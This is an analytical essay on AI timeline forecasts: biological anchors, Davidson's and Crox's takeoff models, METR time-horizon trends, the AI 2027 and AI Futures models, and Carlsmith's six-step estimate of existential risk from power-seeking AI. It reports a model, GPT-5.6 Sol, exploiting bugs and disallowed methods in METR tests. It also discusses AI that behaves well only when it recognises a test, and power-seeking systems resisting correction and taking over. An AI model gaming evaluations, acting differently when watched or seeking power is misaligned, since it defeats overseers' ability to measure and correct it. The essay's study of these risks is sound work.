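| Estimate | Time to halve the computation | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions, depending on the anchor | 2–3.5 years | 22–41% |
| Superforecasters, image recognition to 2030 | 19 months | 54% |
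| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 16 months | 68% |
| Epoch, December 2022 | 9 months | 152% |
| Epoch's figure in Alexander's comparison | 7.6 months | 200% |

Cotra therefore assumed slower progress than her best data showed, and later data showed even faster progress. Alexander attributes the difference to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while there was still plenty of room to improve at the frontier. He reports that the measured speed of progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

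If the rate depends so heavily on the task, the 200% figure is less solid, because using it requires another judgement about which task resembles training a transformative AI. A measure of training efficiency also misses improvements that come after training. Since about 2024, AI systems have gained a lot from using more computation while they answer, which Cotra's model doesn't measure.

The sources also disagree about total growth, which is growth in computation multiplied by improvement in algorithms. Alexander compares forecast growth of 3.6-fold a year (about 2.8 for computation times 1.3 for algorithms) with actual growth of 10.7-fold (3.6 times 3.0). Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and longer training runs, which the forecasts ignored, account for much of the rest.

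Some writers also compare 2.5-fold with 12-fold growth. The 2.5-fold figure is the original growth rate in the interactive version of a later model by Davidson, and it is close to the 2.6-fold growth that Cotra's rates imply after 2025. The 12-fold figure uses a rounder number for growth in computation, which Epoch estimates at four- to fivefold a year.

Cotra also limited how far algorithms could improve, so correcting the speed of algorithmic progress isn't enough to fix her model. The limit was a factor of 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 1,000 for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, 10,000 for the long-horizon anchor and 100,000 for evolution. The next table repeats the simple calculation for each anchor's median, using Cotra's assumptions about hardware and spending.

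| Anchor | Cotra's algorithmic progress | Efficiency triples every year, same limits | Efficiency triples every year, no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | Before 2025 | Before 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2042 | 2039 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2044 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 2063 | 2063 | 2037 |
| Evolution | 2078 | 2078 | 2041 |

For the medium-horizon anchor, faster algorithmic progress doesn't change the date if the limit stays in place. Algorithms reach the limit in 2026 instead of 2040, but the date is still 2044 because it also depends on cheaper hardware and more spending. This probably explains why Hadshar found that adjusting the superforecasters' estimates of algorithmic progress didn't significantly shift the model's output. Testing only the speed would make algorithmic progress seem to hardly matter.

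If efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, it has now improved by a factor of about 730, and another year at that rate would take it past the limit of 1,000. Like the anchor weights, the limits were judgements, but only the limits can soon be proved wrong by data.

The last column also qualifies the finding that the anchors barely matter. Dropping the high and low anchors has little effect because the medium-horizon anchor is in the middle. But moving all the weight to the short- or long-horizon anchor would change the date by 9 to 19 years at Cotra's growth rates, and by about 4 or 5 years with fast progress and no limits.

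### Davidson's takeoff model and its 2025 update

In 2023 Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that lets AI speed up its own development. It measures progress in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of economic tasks, including research on chips and algorithms, and this makes effective compute grow faster. Higher investment also speeds up this growth. In the central version, effective compute has to grow a hundredfold for AI to go from automating 1% of tasks to 20%, and another ten-thousandfold to reach 100%. Alexander reports that these changes moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

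He also reports that John Crox re-ran the model in 2025 with Epoch's growth figures and got about 2030. He attributes this to the corrected growth rates, but Crox also changed another input. Faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034.

The other change lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from about 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². Crox estimated the new figure from how much further AI systems had to go, judging that those of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then built three scenarios, with an average date of 2030. Growth slows modestly in the central scenario and continues at its current rate in the aggressive one.

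So in this model, lowering the requirement had a slightly larger effect than correcting the growth rates. The new requirement is also less certain, because the 2.5% is hard to measure and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. The three scenarios give dates for full automation from 2026 to 2035, and it hasn't happened in 2026.

### Does the method work?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI risk, rejected Cotra's method because he didn't trust the anchors and expected researchers to discover a new approach that would make calculations about existing methods irrelevant. He argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, people had decades to find something better, so transformative AI would probably come sooner. Alexander noted in his 2022 review that Yudkowsky offered few numbers, though he had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030,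 with some reservations.

Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful, because a limit can be informative even when the estimates behind it are rough. If training transformative AI would very probably take no more computation than evolution did, and that much computation will be affordable this century, then transformative AI is likely this century, even if we have no idea how much less would be enough.

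In 2026 Alexander defended much of Cotra's approach. She had expected more computation to keep improving AI and companies to spend enormous sums on it, and both happened. He thinks there has been no change of approach on the scale Yudkowsky had in mind. But he also thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, because deep learning advanced faster than Cotra assumed.

Critics of his review replied that systems that reason at length before answering are the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. They also objected to averaging guesses about something nobody understands. Averaging and multiplying rough guesses works well when the errors are small and random. If five inputs are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. But Cotra's horizon length could be wrong by a factor of a million.

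Others suspected that Cotra had settled on an answer in advance because of social pressure, and would have adjusted other inputs to keep a respectable date if she had known the true rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander found this less convincing the more he looked into it, because she had only one directly relevant study of algorithmic progress. But she chose a slower rate than that study found and added the limits herself, so the study doesn't fully explain her inputs. Both choices made the date later, but this doesn't show why she made them. The superforecasters, working separately, chose spending and hardware inputs that made the date later still.

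The record so far supports parts of both positions. Cotra forecast spending and hardware prices fairly well and algorithmic progress poorly. No one can say yet whether her median of 2052 was wrong, because transformative AI hasn't arrived and that year is a long way off. People who call it a miss mean that most current forecasts are earlier. But the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expects AGI around 2050, if it comes this century.

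If current forecasts are right, the method set a poor limit on how soon transformative AI could come. Alexander notes that it gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving by today's typical median date. He agrees with Hobbhahn that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the key growth rates instead of ranges. The method's limit on how late transformative AI could come hasn't failed, but it won't be properly tested for decades.

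Yudkowsky's success is also limited evidence for his reasoning. A coin toss between "earlier" and "later" would have had an even chance of being right, so getting the direction right favours his judgement over chance by at most two to one.

The anchor weights have hardly been tested either. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, matching today's largest training runs with 2020 methods would take about 5 × 10²⁹ operations. That is well above the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ but below the median of every other anchor. If transformative AI doesn't exist yet, the lifetime anchor's weight should fall from 5% to about 2.6% or less. The other anchors lose much less, so people who disagreed about horizon lengths in 2020 can mostly keep their views after six years of rapid progress.

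Later modellers have tried to replace the biological part with something measurable. Lifland and colleagues, for example, used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed.

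## Forecasts from measured trends, and the assumptions they still need

Since 2025, the most widely discussed forecasts have started from AI performance on tasks for which researchers have measured how long people take. They use a trend that METR keeps re-measuring instead of guesses about the brain. Forecasters still have to judge how far the trend must go before AI can automate research, and whether it will keep the same shape until then.

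### What a time horizon measures

METR collects software tasks and pays skilled people to do them, which gives most tasks a length in human time. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length at which this curve crosses 50%. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

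$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is always shorter. In early 2026 the leading 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 1.5 hours, an eightfold gap.

AIs usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the AI can do every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

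When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the doubling time. It was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks, the doubling times since 2023 and 2024 had been 165 and 109 days, so changing the tasks made progress since 2023 look faster.

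METR's newest measurements came out in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase every year.

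### How solid the measurements are

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current pace.

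Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November set includes much longer tasks, but the longer a task is, the harder it is to find people to do it.

Cheating is a bigger problem than timing. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs or used methods the task disallowed. Its horizon was 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The lowest and highest figures differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the current pace. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

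Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading AI time horizon passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the growth in those years may reflect the choice of tasks. The same finding makes the growth since then more impressive, because the horizon kept doubling quickly after doublings became harder.

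Even when nobody disputes the data, a forecaster has to choose which trend to extend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January, when the leading model's time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. Within two months, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

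### From a horizon to a date

Suppose that the leading 50% horizon was 40 hours in late November 2026 and that a working year has 2,000 hours. If automating the work of a company's software engineers requires a horizon of one working year, the horizon must grow 50-fold, which is 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that takes 20 months.

| Horizon required | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
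|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | Mid-2027 | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 |
| One working year | Mid-2028 | Late 2028 | Late 2029 |
| Three working years | Early 2029 | Mid-2029 | Late 2030 |
| 130 working years | Late 2030 | Mid-2031 | Late 2033 |

Kokotajlo's requirement was three years before he changed his mind in April and one year afterwards. The AI Futures Project's modellers defended the 130-year estimate as possibly reasonable in a discussion of their model. Both requirements are for 80% success. If the eightfold gap between the two horizons persists, using 80% throughout adds three doublings and delays every date in the table by 11 to 19 months.

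METR's three doubling times all come from data, and if the required horizon is one year, they give dates spanning about 16 months. Nobody has measured the required horizon, and raising it from one year to 130 years delays the date by 25 months even at the fastest pace. With steady doubling, only the lowest requirement gives a date in 2027. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than automating coding, so a 2027 forecast for it needs faster growth or some other kind of evidence.

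### Whether the doublings get faster

If each doubling takes a fixed fraction *s* less time than the one before, and the first takes *D* months, then *k* doublings take

$$D \times \frac{1 - (1-s)^k}{s}$$

As *k* grows, the total time approaches *D*/*s*. With *D* at 3.6 months and *s* at 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, in late 2029. It reaches one year after 16 months and 130 years after 26, so assuming this curve makes the choice of required horizon matter less.

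The main argument for this shape is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of task it could handle. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The doubling times have also become shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put them at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

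Shorter doublings have other possible explanations. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, attributes the fast pace to companies' rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. The spending can't keep growing as fast once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the companies' computation, so the post predicts slower progress from 2026 or 2027. METR found that a plain exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date. That doesn't rule out later steepening, and three years of shorter doublings could reflect either a steepening trend or a temporary boost from spending.

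### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. The timelines model behind the scenario used two methods to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. One extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon to the length such a coder would need. The other estimated when AI would reach the top score on a set of research engineering tasks, then added time for each remaining gap between those tasks and real work. Both methods included a speedup in research from AI itself, which made the forecast date earlier.

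METR's data supplied the starting horizon and its doubling time. The forecasters used their own judgment to estimate the required horizon, the time needed to close each gap, the speed-up from AI and the probability that the doublings would get faster. If they did get faster, the model made each doubling 10% shorter than the one before.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which mainly targeted the steepening curve. AI 2027's forecasters had chosen the 10% instead of fitting it, and titotal argued that the resulting curve matched the earlier horizons poorly. Many other curves would have fit the same few points and given very different dates.

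The formula above shows another of titotal's complaints, that the starting point barely matters. Suppose today's AI could manage only one-second tasks instead of one-week tasks. If every doubling took 3.6 months, this would delay a horizon of one working year by more than five years. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the delay would be only 17 months. The forecast from that second model therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve.

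Another critic re-ran the code with changed inputs and concluded that only the two sources of acceleration made a meaningful difference to the headline date. This critic also suspected double counting. If AI is already speeding up research, that could explain why doubling times have become shorter, in which case the shortening can't also be evidence that the trend would steepen without AI's help.

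The modellers replied that these are separate effects and that a forecast should include both. They accepted that the model could have been more rigorous but thought a better version would have reached similar conclusions about how plausible AGI by 2027 was. They argued that any forecast that considers everything relevant has to use some intuitive estimates, and that publishing them is more transparent than giving a date with a vague justification. They also pointed out that the model didn't assume AI's abilities would explode, since at least a tenth of the simulations put superintelligence after 2100.

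That last reply is fair, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the median. The critics were right that the curve's shape was the assumption to highlight, because the 2020s date depended more on it than on the data. They said less about which shape to use instead, and insisting on a steady exponential is also a judgement.

### What changed in the AI Futures Model

The authors replaced the model in December 2025. The AI Futures Model, as they call the new version, put the full automation of coding several years later than the old one, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. It works in stages:

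1. It estimates how effective compute would grow if only humans did the research, and uses this to express the horizon as a function of effective compute instead of the date.
2. It extends that relationship to the required horizon, which gives the effective compute an automated coder needs.
3. It estimates the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level below that, adjusted to match how much AI speeds up coding today.
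4. It combines AI and human coding with the computation available for experiments and with research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The result is the speed of research, which determines how fast effective compute grows.

Cotra's anchors could also supply the effective compute needed, as one of the modellers pointed out.

| Input | What comes from data | What the authors judge |
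|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | METR's measurements | Which years to rely on |
| Required horizon | Nothing directly | Nearly all of it |
| Faster or slower doublings | Recent changes in the trend | Whether they will last |
| Gap between benchmarks and real work | A few comparisons | How much longer it makes the required horizon |
| AI's effect on coding speed | Programmers' own reports | How far to believe them |
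| Research taste | A few indirect measures | How quickly it improves and how much it matters |

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They prefer to extrapolate the gain in coding speed from AI. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and they estimate how long this gain takes to double. Forecasters using this method don't have to choose a required horizon, but they do have to decide how large a gain corresponds to full automation.

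In a basic sensitivity analysis of the original version, the modellers found that some inputs mattered much more than others, and they gave the five most influential ones sliders on the model's website. Their November update is more informative because it compares whole methods. All the dates are for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher and assume no deliberate slowdown.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
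| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| The same, also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Coding speed-up for each point gained on a combined benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
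| AI staff's reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

For research taste, which of the two dates results depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. For the benchmark score, the July date is based on the assumption that AI automated nothing meaningful a year ago, and the December date on the assumption that staff reports are accurate.

The six methods agree more closely than most forecasts of this kind, to within about 16 months, but they are not independent. Several rely on recent data from one company, and all extend a period of unusually fast progress. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organisations independent of the forecasters test such models, as happens with climate and economic models.

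### How far benchmarks are from real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in two hours. It has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about a year and a half of delay. That is less than the delay from raising the required horizon from one working year to 130.

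A constant gap would therefore change a forecast only modestly, but a widening one would change it a lot. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, though this covers only four months at one company.

Time horizons differ across fields in both length and growth rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

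Research taste may be the widest gap for these forecasts. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations in November, its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the runs that Lifland and colleagues kept for matching the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI typically had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026.

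Those two findings are hard to reconcile, although designing evaluations is only one kind of research, and choosing experiments for a language model may be easier. If AI's research taste is worse than the forecasting model assumes, something else must explain the speed-up, and the February 2027 date loses much of its support.

### How the authors' dates moved

| When | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
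|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with medians somewhat later | |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: late 2029 | A new model with less early speed-up |
| April 2026 | The same median: mid-2028 | Faster horizons and a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher: end of 2028 | Small changes after adding coding speed and revenue |
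| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The forecasts shifted to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026, so they don't fit the pattern of constant postponement that critics of such forecasts often expect. The exact size of each shift is uncertain because the milestones differ.

The first move was largely a change of model, and events later in 2025 were consistent with it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in.

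In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, citing METR's revised tasks and newly tested models. That change was based mostly on data, but Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement, which was a judgement. In the simple calculation that started from April's 80% horizon, his two changes together shortened the forecast by 24 months. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine of those months, depending on which change is made first.

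The November change depends mostly on one report, from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) gives the main figures in *前OpenAI研究员改口*. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a combined benchmark score, and since October 2025 they have gained about 29 points a year. METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

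METR then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, so AI's contribution is

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$$

which is the figure that Lifland and colleagues used. With METR's alternative assumptions about difficulty and the same 80%, it could be as low as 1.1 or as high as 2.5. At the low end there would be little reason to bring the date forward.

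Outsiders can't check the most important evidence behind METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw all of it, so its estimate deserves more weight than a company's own claim, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about the 80%.

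Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This is compatible with the earlier finding that progress was behind the scenario, because the grading measured how far AI had come on a range of predictions, while the November figure measures how much AI currently speeds up research. A forecaster who expects the acceleration to continue will care more about the November figure.

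### Longer timelines from similar data

Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. It compounds only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner. People with much longer timelines mostly reject this assumption, and they can do so without disputing METR's time horizon measurements.

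In April 2025 the researcher Ege Erdil set out the opposing view in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, giving a median estimate of about 2045 for the automation of all remote work. Erdil argued that strong results in mathematics and coding are weak evidence of skills that people find easy, such as carrying out a long plan in an unfamiliar setting. Erdil also argued that AI can't improve itself quickly through software alone, because research needs experiments, and experiments need chips that take time and money to build.

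Epoch AI's GATE, an economic model that Erdil helped to build, explicitly models the role of chips and money. Investment buys computation, computation automates tasks, and automation raises output, which pays for further investment. GATE can produce very fast growth with some inputs, so it doesn't by itself imply long timelines. But its growth depends on the whole economy building more hardware, while the AI Futures Model allows research inside AI companies to accelerate on its own. One of the *AI 2027* modellers has said that he disagrees with this kind of framework, not only with GATE's inputs.

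A standard formula from economics shows how much depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computation. Let *L* be the amount of research labour and *C* the computation for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start. If the two matter equally, the speed of research is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The number ρ measures how easily labour and computation can replace each other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of *LC*, and more labour always helps. At ρ = −1, a shortage of either limits output. In the table, computation is fixed and AI multiplies the labour.

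| Research labour | Speed of research, ρ near 0 | Speed of research, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 times as much | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times as much | 10 | 1.98 |

In the last column, even unlimited AI labour can't double the speed of research. In the middle column, a hundredfold increase in AI labour makes research ten times as fast, and the extra progress can produce better AI and more labour. Two forecasters could agree on every horizon METR has measured and still disagree by decades because one uses a ρ near 0 and the other uses −1.

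METR's report gives some evidence on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far that would prevent further acceleration. But a 1.7-fold speed-up is possible with about 2.9 times as much labour if ρ is near 0, or 5.7 times as much if ρ is −1, and nobody has measured AI's contribution to research labour precisely enough to tell these apart. Erdil's position would be much harder to defend if the speed-up passed the ceiling of 2 while computation for experiments stayed fixed, though a higher weight on labour would raise that ceiling.

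## Estimates of catastrophe built by multiplying probabilities

Forecasters who want more than a single guess at how likely advanced AI is to end in catastrophe often split the catastrophe into steps. They estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, then multiply these probabilities. They can't get the overall probability from a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, and no trend measures it directly. The best-known estimate of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, where Cotra and Davidson had produced their forecasts.

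### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system like this with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek power and resist correction.

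Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have happened. The last column shows what the final estimate would be if the step in that row were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Estimate if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 6.4% |
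| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
| Harmful failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| Takeover: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

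The product is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

or about 5% by 2070. Carlsmith describes this as a lower bound, because AI could seize power without every step being true. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, for example, with no strong incentive. He would add one or two percentage points for such cases.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%, without saying in his note which steps had changed. Changes to the first two steps, capability and incentives, can't explain the increase alone, because even if both were certain, his other figures would give only 9.9%. He must have become more pessimistic about a later step, or about catastrophes that skip a step.

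### What evidence bears on each step

The 65% for capability came from Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, which drew on expert opinion and Open Philanthropy's research. The choices of anchor and prior behind those sources therefore also affect his risk estimate. His 65% is close to the 60% that Cotra's 2020 model gave for transformative AI by about 2064. Davidson's central estimate for AGI was only 20% by 2100. Using that figure for the first step would lower the risk to 1.6%, though Davidson's AGI is a more demanding milestone than the systems Carlsmith has in mind.

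Evidence has improved most on the step about whether AI will be capable enough by 2070. In 2021 no one had measured AI time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete. AI can now finish software tasks that take a person about a week, and Williams reported in 2026 that a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who now treats capability by 2070 as nearly certain and keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets an overall risk of just under 8%.

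Carlsmith based his estimate for incentives on his sense of which tasks need planning and an understanding of the wider world. His main doubt was that collections of specialised tools might do the same work. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem now shows that at least one company finds planning systems worth running on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that those systems need to understand power.

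Alignment difficulty is much harder to measure. Carlsmith thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems. But he expected full control of an AI's goals to be very difficult with current methods, because developers select systems for their behaviour without directly choosing or understanding their goals. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs or used forbidden methods, which shows that a capable model can still do what its developers don't want. However, cheating on a task is very different from seeking power over people, and this step of the argument also requires that safe systems be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive.

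*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as a set of closely related claims, one of which is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. Researchers can test for this, but a positive result would make their other tests less informative, since a system that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

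Some researchers have also tried to show mathematically that many different goals would lead an agent to seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such theorems and argues that these challenges affect two prominent examples. If he is right, the theorems give little reason to raise the probabilities for alignment difficulty or harmful failures. Carlsmith has since conceded that in his 2021 report he paid too little attention to the trade-offs an AI would face in deciding whether to seek power.

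The step about harmful failures requires a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and no AI failure has come close to that. The absence of such a failure is only weak evidence of safety, because systems with all three of Carlsmith's properties are new if they exist at all. A failure that large would be strong evidence of danger, because it would confirm the first four steps, and his probabilities for the last two would then give a 38% risk.

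There is no direct evidence about takeover, so people argue from how societies responded to other disasters. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI risk. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he expects the world to waste any warning from AI, as he thinks it did with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed to the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He thinks an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that kept building large computing clusters.

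The final step is mostly a value judgement. Someone who thinks AI systems would create a good future without us might give it a probability well below 95%, and no experiment could show they were wrong.

Most of the new evidence concerns capability and incentives. There is still little evidence on alignment difficulty and takeover, the two steps assigned a 40% probability. Raising either probability to 100% would multiply the estimate by 2.5.

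### How errors add up

Changing any factor in a product changes the result by the same proportion. Halving any one of Carlsmith's probabilities halves his final estimate to 2.6%, so a poorly supported probability affects the estimate as much as a well-supported one.

Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. Adding ten percentage points to each step, with the last capped at 100%, raises the estimate to 12.7%. Subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.6%. The first estimate is almost eight times the second, yet few people could say whether their true confidence in one of these claims is 55% or 65%. Someone who gives all six steps 90% gets 53%.

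Carlsmith ran a similar test with low and high values for each step and got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also advises caution because detailed pictures of the future like his usually turn out to be wrong, and because most of the people he discusses AI risk with were already worried about it.

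### Does listing steps push the answer down?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's estimate is far too low, partly because of the method. People who want to seem reasonable tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If they give each of *n* steps about 50%, the product is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, whatever the subject is. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these two figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

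His criticism depends on how people handle steps with a common cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at managing AI. Each of six steps towards disaster has a 20% chance in a competent world and an 80% chance in an incompetent one. If we don't know which world we are in, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. The correct answer is 13%, because an incompetent world would go through all six steps about 26% of the time.

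Multiplication still works here if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The probabilities rise from 50% for the first step to 68% for the second and 76% for the third, because each step that goes wrong is evidence that the world is incompetent. Soares complains that people don't raise their later estimates nearly enough. He thinks this explains a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who multiplied a series of stages and concluded that Donald Trump was unlikely to win the Republican nomination. If Trump was a very effective campaigner, he was likely to get through all the stages.

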